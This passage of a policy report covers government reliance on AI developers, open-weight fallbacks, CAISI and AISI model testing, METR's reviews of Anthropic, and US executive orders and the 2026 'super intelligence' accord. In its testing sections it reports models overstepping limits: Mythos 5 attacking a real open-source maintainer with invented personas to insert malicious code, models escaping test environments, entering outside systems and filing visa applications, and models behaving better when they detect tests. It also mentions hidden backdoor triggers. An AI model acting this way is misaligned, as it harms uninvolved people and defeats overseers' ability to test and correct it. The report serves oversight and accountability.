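An agency also needs to take its work with it when it leaves a developer. Besides owning its data and the model's answers, it needs to be able to give a replacement supplier the standing instructions, the test questions, the document store's settings and the record of answers that staff corrected. If the developer adapted its model to the agency's work, the agency should keep the examples used to adapt it, since the adapted model will stay with the developer. The order should list all these items and require formats that another company's software can read.

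Finally, the agency can practise using its standby model. Suppose 100 caseworkers spend two hours every quarter doing real work on it. At $60 an hour, this costs $12,000 each time, or $48,000 a year, which is 2.4% of a $2 million annual order. The first rehearsal would probably reveal expired passwords, a missing security approval or instructions that don't work well on the standby model. The agency could then fix these problems while its main supplier is still available.

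These terms work best for planned changes and ordinary disputes. They can't make a bankrupt developer keep its servers running or override a government order like the one of June 2026. The contract documents that Biddle obtained were heavily redacted, so it is hard to tell how far the Pentagon has protected itself. The Pentagon's policy also makes it harder to keep a fixed version of a model. Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of release, which leaves little time to find out whether the old one was better at a particular job.

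### Open-weight models as a fallback

Once a government has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot withdraw that copy. Grogan argues that such models therefore give a state the firmest control, despite their apparent openness. A government that holds the weights does not have to worry about the developer's usage policy or finances.

Open models are close to the best commercial ones but still lag them, though Grogan also wrote in March 2026 that they had matched commercial models for most tasks. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap as the time open-weight models take to reach scores that closed models achieved earlier. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

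Other measurements are similar. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi scored 55 on one widely used index in October, ahead of several closed models and three points below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. A general index is a rough guide to how well a model would handle benefit claims or intelligence reports, so an agency would have to run its own tests. But a three-month lag would make little difference to most office work.

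#### The strongest models are Chinese

A developer could train a model to behave well until it encounters a particular phrase or situation, and nobody can yet reliably find such a trigger by inspecting the weights. A defence ministry would therefore hesitate to use Moonshot's model even if Moonshot has not done this. Running the model on an isolated network would stop it from sending secrets abroad, but it could still write software with a subtle flaw or leave something out of a summary.

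If the US government avoids Chinese models, it therefore accepts an extra lag of 84 days, the difference between the two lags in Raschka's figures. That seems acceptable for sensitive work. The choice of American models may also improve. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Nvidia is rapidly expanding its Nemotron family of open models because it expects them to increase demand for its chips and software. That gives Nvidia a reason to keep publishing models even if it earns nothing from them directly. Michael said in May that open models were a new effort at the Pentagon.

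An allied government might weigh the risks differently. It could download an American open-weight model or Kimi, and its copy would be safe from a later order in Washington or Beijing, but it would still depend on foreign companies for successors. If nobody published a better open-weight model for a year, a copy that started 93 days behind would end up about 15 months behind.

#### What the government has to do for itself

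Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). If each parameter takes up one byte, the weights for a single running copy fill the memory of about 16 specialised chips with 192 gigabytes each. An agency with thousands of users would need many copies, along with spares, electricity and staff to run them. Compression can reduce the memory needed, but it sometimes lowers quality.

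The agency also takes over work that a closed developer does for its customers. It has to build its own safety systems, watch for misuse, and repair the software around the model. When someone publishes a new way to trick the model, an agency employee has to notice and respond. If the model gives bad advice about a drug dose, the agency can't call a developer for help and probably can't sue anyone.

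The agency can pay a contractor to do much of this work. It would again depend on a supplier, but one that is easier to replace, since several companies can host the same weights and the agency can take its copy to a competitor. For a fallback, a tested copy on a few chips and the right to rent more might be enough. The agency would then have to decide which staff get access first in an emergency.

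If the Pentagon had its own model, it would not have to ask a developer to waive a usage policy or loosen a filter, and it could train out refusals it disliked. People who think elected governments should set these limits may welcome that. But a developer's objection would no longer draw attention to a questionable use, as Anthropic's did, and officials would have to rely on the law and on colleagues willing to speak up.

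### Public engineers and an allied project

All these remedies need people in government who understand the technology. In mid-2025, the Pentagon's AI office had important posts vacant and faced rumours of cuts or a merger just as it was taking on its agreement with OpenAI, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Toh and Mullins trace the military's dependence on AI companies to a decades-long shift towards private suppliers. Hiring a few specialists will not quickly reverse that shift.

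Even a team of twenty engineers could make a difference. At a full cost of $300,000 each, they would cost $6 million a year. They could test new versions, maintain the software between users and models, and run the switching rehearsals. If changing suppliers would cost an agency $12 million, it would recover the team's cost by avoiding one such bill every two years. The engineers would not need the rare skills required to train a frontier model, but the government would still compete for them with companies that pay more.

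These engineers would make the government a better customer, but it would still need someone to supply the models. Belfield goes much further, proposing that the United States, its democratic allies and the leading AI companies form a partnership to train frontier models. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allied countries get access according to how much money and resources they contribute.

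The proposal has five phases:

1. The members agree on a pilot project, choose its companies and location, and order the next generation of AI chips in advance.
2. They build a computing cluster and train a frontier model, with safety tests before, during and after training. Members get access through a central service, or the partnership sends the weights to a licensed body in each country.
3. If the pilot succeeds, they repeat it on a larger scale with each new generation of chips, roughly every one to two years.
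4. Private and national projects join. Chipmakers sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to the partnership.
5. The partnership reaches agreements with rivals such as China, which do not become members but can verify some of what it is doing.

Belfield expects that by 2030 a frontier cluster will require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, which members could share. Belfield concedes that the F-35 programme is also a warning, because it is notorious for delays and rising costs. The partnership would also need very tight security, and researchers used to working from home might have to accept background checks, travel restrictions and windowless rooms.

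Belfield compares the allied partnership with private and purely national projects on seven qualities. The partnership ranks first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are judgements, based on the argument that several governments would debate decisions that one company or country might make alone, and that a comfortable lead over rivals would remove the pressure to cut corners on safety.

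#### From four projects to one

The fourth phase would concentrate power to an extraordinary degree. Belfield acknowledges that frontier development might go from about four projects to one, with fewer research approaches and a more bureaucratic organisation in charge. But Belfield argues that rising costs were already concentrating development in a few companies, and that Congress and the courts would have to supervise the partnership closely.

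The reply is not enough, because going from four developers to one would leave customers with no alternative. The earlier move from many developers to four still let them switch, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude. Courts and legislatures could punish abuse, but they could not provide a second model. A fault in the partnership's model, a strike by its staff or a bad decision by its leaders would affect every member at once, which is the extreme case of the shared risk in the two-supplier example.

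The case for pooling costs also looks weaker than it did in 2024. Belfield thought that frontier training would become too expensive for start-ups and open-source projects, but two years later the start-up Moonshot was about three months behind the best closed models. Governments that can accept a short lag therefore have a far cheaper option than an alliance-wide megaproject.

Allies would also still depend on the US government. Belfield expects it to make the main decisions, consulting other members but giving them no formal vote, and expects the computers to be in the United States. Members could complain or leave. If they got access only through a central service, the United States could cut them off, as it did in June 2026. Sending model weights to a licensed body in each country would protect members much better against a cutoff, but each additional copy would be another target for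 thieves.

The first two phases are easier to defend than the fourth. A pilot could give governments a model they control and teach their staff how to train and test one, while private developers continued to compete. Members could decide before they start that the partnership will never get exclusive rights to chips.

### Matching the remedy to the dependence

A small benefits office would probably benefit most from continuity terms and quarterly rehearsals. A defence ministry has more reason to own the software around its models. An allied government worried about depending on Washington needs model weights on its own servers.

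| Remedy | Dependence it reduces | Main cost | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | On one developer's prices, terms and performance | A security review and regular tests for each model | On the clouds, chips and policies that suppliers share |
| Replaceable architecture | On software built around one model | Engineers to build and run the surrounding layers | On another model that will do the task, and on the integrator if it owns the layers |
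| Continuity terms | On the developer's timetable for changes | Higher prices, older versions and time for rehearsals | On a developer that may go bankrupt or receive a government order |
| Open-weight model | On permission to keep using a model | Hosting, safeguards and a lag of about three to six months | On chips, and on companies that publish newer models |
| In-house engineers | On suppliers' knowledge of their own products | Salaries and long-term recruitment | On a developer for the model |
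| Allied partnership | On private developers | Possibly hundreds of billions of dollars | On the partnership and the US government that leads it |

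## Government testing of models under voluntary agreements

A government that can easily switch suppliers still needs to know what each model can do. It can download and test an open-weight model on its own, but it needs the developer's help to test a closed one properly. Only the developer can provide the model before release, turn off the filters around it, or share its records of how the model has misbehaved.

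### How a test works

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) do most government testing. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is the industry's main contact in the US government, so developers can bring it models to test. CAISI can also ask for a model, but the developer can refuse.

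Testing a model with ordinary access is a poor guide to what an attacker could get from it, because attackers look for ways around the filters. Developers therefore often give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The testers can also work in classified settings.

In a typical test of hacking ability, testers put the model in a simulated computer network, called a cyber range, and ask it to find a protected piece of data. The model works alone over many steps. Testers can sometimes read its full chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. Testers who also have access to internal documents can learn whether the developer's staff had already seen the model do something dangerous that a tester might never reproduce.

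NIST's announcement sets no minimum length for a test. The length matters because a model can do more when it can use more computing power on a task, as AISI found when it raised the usual caps on that power. A tester who gets a model three days before launch might conclude that the model can't break into a network when it only needed a longer run.

The results go to the developer and to officials. At CAISI, specialists from across the government can take part in a test and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The public sees much less. AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which reported a clear improvement over earlier models. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models not yet released, but NIST did not list them.

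Neither body can delay a release under these agreements. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, but it used an export order, after a report by Amazon's researchers. That order may still affect testing, because CAISI is part of the same department and a developer might now wonder whether a flaw it shows to CAISI could become grounds for another order.

### From the first agreements to CAISI

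Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first US testing agreements in August 2024, with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created after a 2023 executive order. The institute and its British counterpart had agreed that April to test models jointly, and they published results for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and for OpenAI's o1 in December.

The American institute kept testing models after the Trump administration renamed it CAISI, although many people had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its two older ones to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the president's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put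 rapid innovation first.

The agreements have therefore outlasted a change of president, but the new administration could rewrite their terms without Congress. Leadership at CAISI, which does the testing, is also insecure. Axios reported that its director, Chris Fall, replaced a former Anthropic employee who was pushed out after four days.

AISI resembles CAISI in its legal position but publishes far more of its work.

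| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers it has agreements or research partnerships with | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft |
| Access | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Similar, with filters off for cyber tests |
| Published figures | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | More than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 |
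| Power to delay a release | None under the agreements | None under the agreements |

These figures are hard to compare because one counts tests and the other counts people two years earlier. NIST's announcement gives no staff numbers or budget for CAISI. AISI's Alignment Project had raised £27 million with its partners by February 2026, but that money pays for outside research, not for testing models. An outsider therefore can't work out how many people examine each new model, or for how long.

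The two bodies still cooperate. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that it was less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models.

### The July 2026 test of Mythos 5

A few days after that assessment, one of AISI's own tests went wrong. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs across seven models. In ten of those runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

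According to AISI's *Incident Report*, nine of the ten runs were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had none in 44 runs. This points to something particular about Mythos 5, but the nine runs are weaker evidence than nine independent failures would be, because some later runs found and reused accounts that an earlier run had left behind.

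#### What AISI was responsible for

AISI ran the machines and designed the test. It left the internet open so that the models could download tools, and turned off the developers' cyber filters, as it usually did. It did not tell the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the intended route look impossible.

The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and stopped every run within an hour. Nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider as models improved.

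AISI had some warning before the July incident. In April, it had reported that an AI agent in one of its sandboxes, or sealed test environments, had worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity despite precautions. After the July incident, AISI began adding tighter network controls and live monitoring. It also scanned about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

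#### What Anthropic was responsible for

Anthropic trained the model. The missing filters help explain why nothing blocked the attack, but they don't explain why Mythos 5 attempted it.

AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They stopped the record just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Yet when they asked it directly, it often answered that the attack would harm a real person.

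Six of the seven models in that comparison, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked despite giving similar answers. So although AISI's errors made the incident possible, a better-trained model would probably not have attacked the maintainer.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) agrees with AISI on the main facts and calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The company's first statement, in August, focused more on testing. It called for a "broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic was poorly placed to criticize the open internet connection, because it had made a similar mistake in its own cyber tests, telling Claude that it had no internet access when it did.

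The two accounts differ over why newer Claude models behave better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) attributes the change to either improved training or awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think awareness may account for part of the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5. They had to leave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognised simulations too often. This is a serious problem for government testers, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass.

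#### Who held the evidence

AISI had the transcripts, and Anthropic knew how it had trained the model. The two agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. But Järviniemi and colleagues could not establish whether Anthropic's training had caused the gap between the model's answers and its actions, which would have required detailed information about the training process. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. An outside review makes sense because both original investigators had helped cause the incident.

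Nobody had asked the maintainer to take part in a government test. If the code had got through and damaged someone's systems, the victim might have struggled to decide whether to sue the British government, Anthropic or both. According to The Record, this and similar incidents have raised questions about liability and disclosure. A testing agreement could settle in advance who pays for damage and how quickly the parties must warn those affected. In this case AISI contacted GitHub, which hosted the project, and published its report a week after discovering the attack.

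### What METR could establish from Anthropic's report

METR also reviews the risk reports in which Anthropic assesses how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. METR has no government powers, but its experience is useful to CAISI and AISI, which also rely on evidence that developers choose to share.

METR based its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

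The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

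The outside reviewers could judge from the document whether the conclusion followed from the evidence and whether the public version fairly represented the private one, but they could not tell whether the evidence was complete. If a developer reports that its monitor caught nine of ten harmful actions that staff had planted as a test, a reviewer can object that ten is too few. But without access to the monitor, the reviewer can't run more tests or find out whether staff tried twenty and reported only ten.

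METR had much wider access for its next assessment, on 5 November, including to extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This time, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they must rely on METR's account of what it showed.

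The access was still useful, because METR could not have challenged Anthropic so precisely without seeing the private figures. Anthropic had said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

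Assessments can avoid heavy redaction. In the spring, METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from a few cases it identifies, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The November assessment may have been so heavily redacted because research methods are more useful to a rival than safety records.

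### Whether a tester who can be refused presses hard

Supporters of voluntary access can argue that it is fast. CAISI added three developers and revised two agreements without waiting for legislation, and NIST says the agreements are flexible enough to keep up with AI. Voluntary access also lets investigators draw on developers' expertise. Järviniemi and colleagues compared findings with Anthropic's researchers throughout their investigation, and would probably have learned less from lawyers answering a formal demand for documents.

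Voluntary access may also encourage candour. thezvi's newsletter commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* picks out several alarming admissions in Anthropic's August risk report, including that the company had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had let unmonitored agents reach sensitive resources. A company that expected a fine for each admission would be tempted to disclose less. But Anthropic decided which admissions to make, and it shared some examples only with METR.

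Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has authority only as long as Anthropic allows it, and is too close to the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company staff and that it works from a centre that also hosts some of those staff. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to give up the audit.

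On 15 October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, and Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. This addresses part of the complaint about access but not the one about authority. Amodei had compared such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. The outside auditors that developers promised under the White House accord could face the same problem.

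Gyges is right about authority, but the record doesn't suggest that testers without it go easy on developers. In February 2026, AISI published an automated method for getting past the defences of the best-protected AI systems. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. METR said publicly that Anthropic's case was inadequate, even though Anthropic could have vetoed the review.

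Criticism has also changed what Anthropic writes. After reviewing the February version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users, METR (2026) received a revised version in March and expected the public version to follow it. The same thing happened in May with a different report, which METR (2026) also expected to change. There is less evidence that testing improves the models themselves. NIST credits the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements" but doesn't describe any flaw that a developer fixed before release.

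All of this evidence comes from testers who were given access. If a developer refuses a request, or grants it too late for a proper test, outsiders may never hear about it. If IPPR is right that the US government asked developers to withhold new models from AISI, the institute can lose access even when a developer wants to provide it.

Some bills would make testing mandatory, which could take away developers' power to refuse. Even without a new law, CAISI and AISI could publish a short record for every major release, listing when they asked for the model, when they got it, which safeguards were off and whether the developer turned down any request. The record would reveal no trade secrets, and it would let outsiders distinguish a model that passed lengthy tests from one that testers had for only an afternoon.

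## Executive orders and voluntary accords as sources of lasting rules

CAISI's testing agreements outlasted the president under whom they began, but a durable rule would not have depended on his successor's choice to keep it. Four tests help to show how durable a rule is:

1. Who can change it alone?
2. How fast can they change it?
3. Who can enforce it?
4. Does it survive a quarrel between the parties, or an election?

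A rule can last a long time without being legally enforceable. Nobody can sue over a public promise as such, but the promise may outlast several presidents because nobody has to renew it.

### The commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced that seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had agreed to AI safeguards. Among other things, they promised to have their models tested internally and externally before release, to protect unreleased weights from theft, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The White House was already preparing an executive order and intended to seek bipartisan legislation, according to the summary in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence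 Companies* (2023) announced eight more signatories that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024.

Any of these companies could have dropped its promises at any time. O'Brien and Miller, reporting on the July announcement, noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

Nobody withdrew the commitments after the 2024 election. The companies had said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and no such federal regulations have. But leaving a commitment in place doesn't mean a company is keeping it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) scored the sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their conduct. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%. Eleven of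 the sixteen scored zero on protecting model weights.

Some of those eleven may have had good security and, understandably, preferred not to describe it. But two years after the promise, the public could not tell whether most of the companies had kept it.

### An order that lasted 448 days

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, which must follow it. It can impose duties on private companies only where Congress has already granted the president that power. For his most demanding rule, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth later considered using against Anthropic. The rule required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to inform the Commerce Department and share the results of its safety tests.

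Biden's executive order had briefly turned part of a voluntary promise into a legal duty. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made companies report every quarter, but it had not finished the regulation when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. If the department had finished in time, Trump's appointees would probably have needed months to repeal the regulation, because they would have had to publish a proposal and consider comments first.

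Some of what agencies had done under the order was harder to undo than the order itself. The AI Safety Institute continued under a new name. Agencies had hired more than 200 people by July 2024 through a recruitment drive called the AI Talent Surge, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Revoking the order did not itself dismiss them, although the new administration soon shrank the federal workforce by other means.

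### Two memos and their replacements

The Office of Management and Budget issued two memos while the order was in force, one on how agencies use AI and one on how they buy it. Trump's revocation of the order did not cover them. On 23 January 2025, he told the office to revise both within 60 days, and it published the replacements after 70 days.

| Instrument | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
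| Voluntary commitments | 21 July 2023 | No formal end | 1,231 days by 3 December 2026 |
| Executive order | 30 October 2023 | 20 January 2025 | 448 days |
| Memo on using AI | 28 March 2024 | 3 April 2025 | 371 days |
| Memo on buying AI | 24 September 2024 | 3 April 2025 | 191 days |

The memos had practical force for much less time than that. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt the main safeguards on AI use, so those safeguards were compulsory for 123 days, and for less in agencies that had obtained an extension. The purchasing memo began to apply to new tenders on 23 March 2025, eleven days before its replacement came out.

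But the new text on AI use kept a good deal of the old one.

| | Memo of March 2024 | Memo of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People in charge | A chief AI officer in each agency and a governance board in the larger ones | The same |
| Public record | A yearly list of the agency's AI uses | The same |
| Uses with stricter rules | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | A single "high-impact" category |
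| Safeguards for those uses | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, a way to appeal | The same in outline |
| Discrimination | A duty to look for unequal effects and reduce them | No separate duty |
| Affected people | Notice of a decision against them, and a way to opt out where practicable | No separate duty to give either |
| Exceptions | The chief AI officer can waive a safeguard | The same |
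| Deadline for safeguards | 1 December 2024 | April 2026 |

Both purchasing memos also directed agencies to avoid vendor lock-in and to stop suppliers from training models on non-public government data without permission. The new memo added a preference for American AI.

The law explains part of the overlap. Congress had already required the office to give agencies guidance on AI and required agencies to list their uses of it, so Trump could change the memos but could not leave agencies without guidance. The lists were also partly his own idea, since he had ordered agencies in December 2020 to compile them.

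Usefulness probably explains the rest. A president who wants agencies to use more AI still needs someone in each agency to be in charge of it, and politicians don't campaign against testing software before agencies use it to decide who gets a pension. The duties on discrimination were much more vulnerable because Trump had campaigned against such policies. The Biden rule that burdened developers most, the duty to report large training runs, disappeared completely. Judging by this one change of president, a rule is more likely to last if it helps officials run their own agencies, and less likely to if it uses a political opponent's vocabulary or costs an industry money.

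The office hardly changed the safeguards, but it set a new deadline, so agencies did not have to show that the safeguards were in place for another year. The continuity between the two documents would therefore have given a benefits claimant little protection in the summer of 2025.

### A voluntary framework that stayed secret

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI, and by early August his administration had used it to produce a voluntary framework for vetting frontier models before release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, puts "voluntary framework" in quotation marks and traces the framework to the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

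The White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating AI models. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. Outsiders therefore cannot apply any of the four tests to the framework. They don't know who can amend it or what a company promises by taking part, and if officials waived it for a favoured company, nobody else would notice.

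Taking part may also be less voluntary than it looks, because the framework was ready only weeks after the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5.

### The accord of 29 September 2026

Trump did publish the next agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on his social media site. He and the heads of six companies signed it on 29 September. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and that same day he ordered agencies to use it. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In December, officials listed SpaceX instead of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

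Amazon and Microsoft joined the 2023 commitments but are not among the signatories. Five of the six companies that signed had also made the 2023 commitments, so they were promising outside scrutiny of their models for the second time in just over three years.

The document takes up one page, plus a page of signatures, and its title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of its contents. The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

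- **Internal controls** to monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and to keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team** with the power to make sure that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** to assess whether the controls work.
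- **An independent committee of the board of directors** to receive reports from the teams and auditors and make sure the company acts on them.

Recent disclosures by AI developers prompted the wording about hacking. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed cases in which their models got out of test environments. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

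The structure resembles the one banks use to manage risk, in which the people running a business check themselves, a separate team checks them, and auditors and directors check everyone. The model is sensible, but a regulator can punish everyone in a bank's chain if it fails, and the accord has no equivalent. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they would carry out the steps even if not required to.

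Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The comparison is weak because a constitution is meant to stop whoever is in power from changing the rules alone, while any signatory can quickly abandon the accord. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", but David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

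#### The task force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

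The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which started a 120-day clock. If counted from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the members asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

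The task force had moved faster on a smaller matter, taking its first "action" because a model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications to the State Department, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. By mid-October it had told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The accord gave the task force no power to enforce that warning.

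#### The deadlines

The accord contained no dates, but on 3 December, 65 days after the signing, the task force and the companies agreed on some. The table combines the September text with the White House's December statement, as reported in Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

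| Layer | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | Have minimum internal standards in place | When the controls must work, and in which "critical areas" |
| Internal team | Form it | – | Its size and powers |
| External auditor | Hire one | – | When the audit must end, and whether outsiders see the results |
| Board committee | – | "Aim" to have it meet and review compliance | What follows if it finds a breach |

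The order of these steps is odd. The companies have to hire auditors a month before they need to have any standards for the auditors to check. Board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day those standards are due, when no audit has to be finished. A committee that meets on 29 January could find that its company has met every deadline without learning whether any of its controls work. The first meeting can still be a useful start, but directors could conclude little from a clean result.

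The term "critical areas" leaves a larger gap. In September, the companies gave three examples of what they would monitor. In December, they agreed to announce a process for monitoring "the alignment of models around critical areas". Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has defined the phrase. It presumably covers cybersecurity and biosecurity, since the companies also agreed to draw up roadmaps on both. It is less clear whether it covers a model that deceives its own developer, or one that helps to train its successor. Each company can decide for itself which areas are critical, and an auditor hired to check the controls in those areas would have no reason to examine others.

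#### Who could enforce it

Neither the September text nor the December dates carry a penalty. If a company has hired nobody by New Year's Day, the task force can complain publicly or privately. According to Faisal, the task force will send its messages to the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This reduces the number of meetings, but hearing from six companies through their own association may make it harder for the government to tell which of them is falling behind.

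A signatory might still face legal consequences indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission, run by Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's vice chairs, can act against businesses that deceive their customers and has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. If a company advertised that an independent auditor checks its models but had never hired one, the commission might have a case. It would have a much weaker case against a company that hired a friendly auditor and asked it easy questions. Ferguson or a successor would also have to be willing to bring either case.

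The administration also has powers outside the accord. Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic and has threatened uncooperative AI companies with export controls, is another vice chair. A company that ignored the deadlines might reasonably worry about its export licences or defence contracts. This pressure could be quite effective, but no written rule sets out which failure leads to which consequence, so officials could punish one company for a trivial breach while ignoring a serious one by a company they like.

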